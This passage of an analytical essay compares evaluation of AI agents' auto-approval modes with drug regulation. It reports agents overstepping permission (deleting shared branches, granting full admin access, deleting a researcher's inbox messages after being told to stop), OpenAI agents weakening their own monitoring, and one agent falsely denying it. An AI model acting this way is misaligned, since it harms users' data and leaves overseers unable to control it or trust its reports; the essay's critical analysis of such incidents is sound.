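The main thing missing is an independent reviewer. Anthropic chose what to measure and judged the results itself. It also stood to gain, since agents that work longer without interruption are more useful to customers. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). To its credit, it published unflattering results, including the 17% miss rate.

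Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through the existing prompts. An independent reviewer would probably have questioned that comparison, because Yan's experiment suggests that people do better with fewer prompts in plainer language. A stricter test would have compared auto mode with an improved version of manual approval. The FDA's advisers raised a similar objection to testing therapy chatbots only against a waiting list. A reviewer could also have asked for a randomised comparison of auto mode and manual approval.

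A new default also has a more immediate effect than a new indication, because it changes what users get even if they do nothing. When the FDA adds a use to a drug's label, doctors still decide whether to prescribe the drug for it. This difference is a reason to demand better evidence for a default than for an optional setting.

### Agents that read permission too broadly

An AI agent has to interpret its instructions, and it can conclude that the user has allowed more than the user intended. A patient may take more tablets than the doctor prescribed, but the drug itself plays no part in interpreting the prescription.

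Anthropic's internal log contains several examples. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent found copies on a shared server and tried to delete those too, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case, someone asked for access to view billing information, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control. Anthropic attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but takes steps the user hasn't authorised.

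OpenAI reported two more serious cases in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents working on internal coding jobs weakened the systems monitoring them. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later told its user, falsely, that it hadn't done so.

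OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions and better training might correct an overzealous agent, but an agent that tends to avoid monitoring could find another way to interpret clearer instructions. The false denial makes benign over-persistence less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

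In either case, the agent's actual autonomy may differ from the setting the deployer chose. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop. A written instruction works only if the agent interprets it correctly, whereas a properly configured sandbox that the agent can't alter doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company-wide requirement that employees run Codex inside a sandbox, whatever their individual preferences.

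Automated checkers, like the agents they check, can misjudge what a user has authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its checker had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a general request to tidy up work as approval for an irreversible deletion. A pharmacist who is unsure what a doctor meant can phone and ask, but auto mode saves time by asking users less often, so it has to resolve more of these doubts without them.
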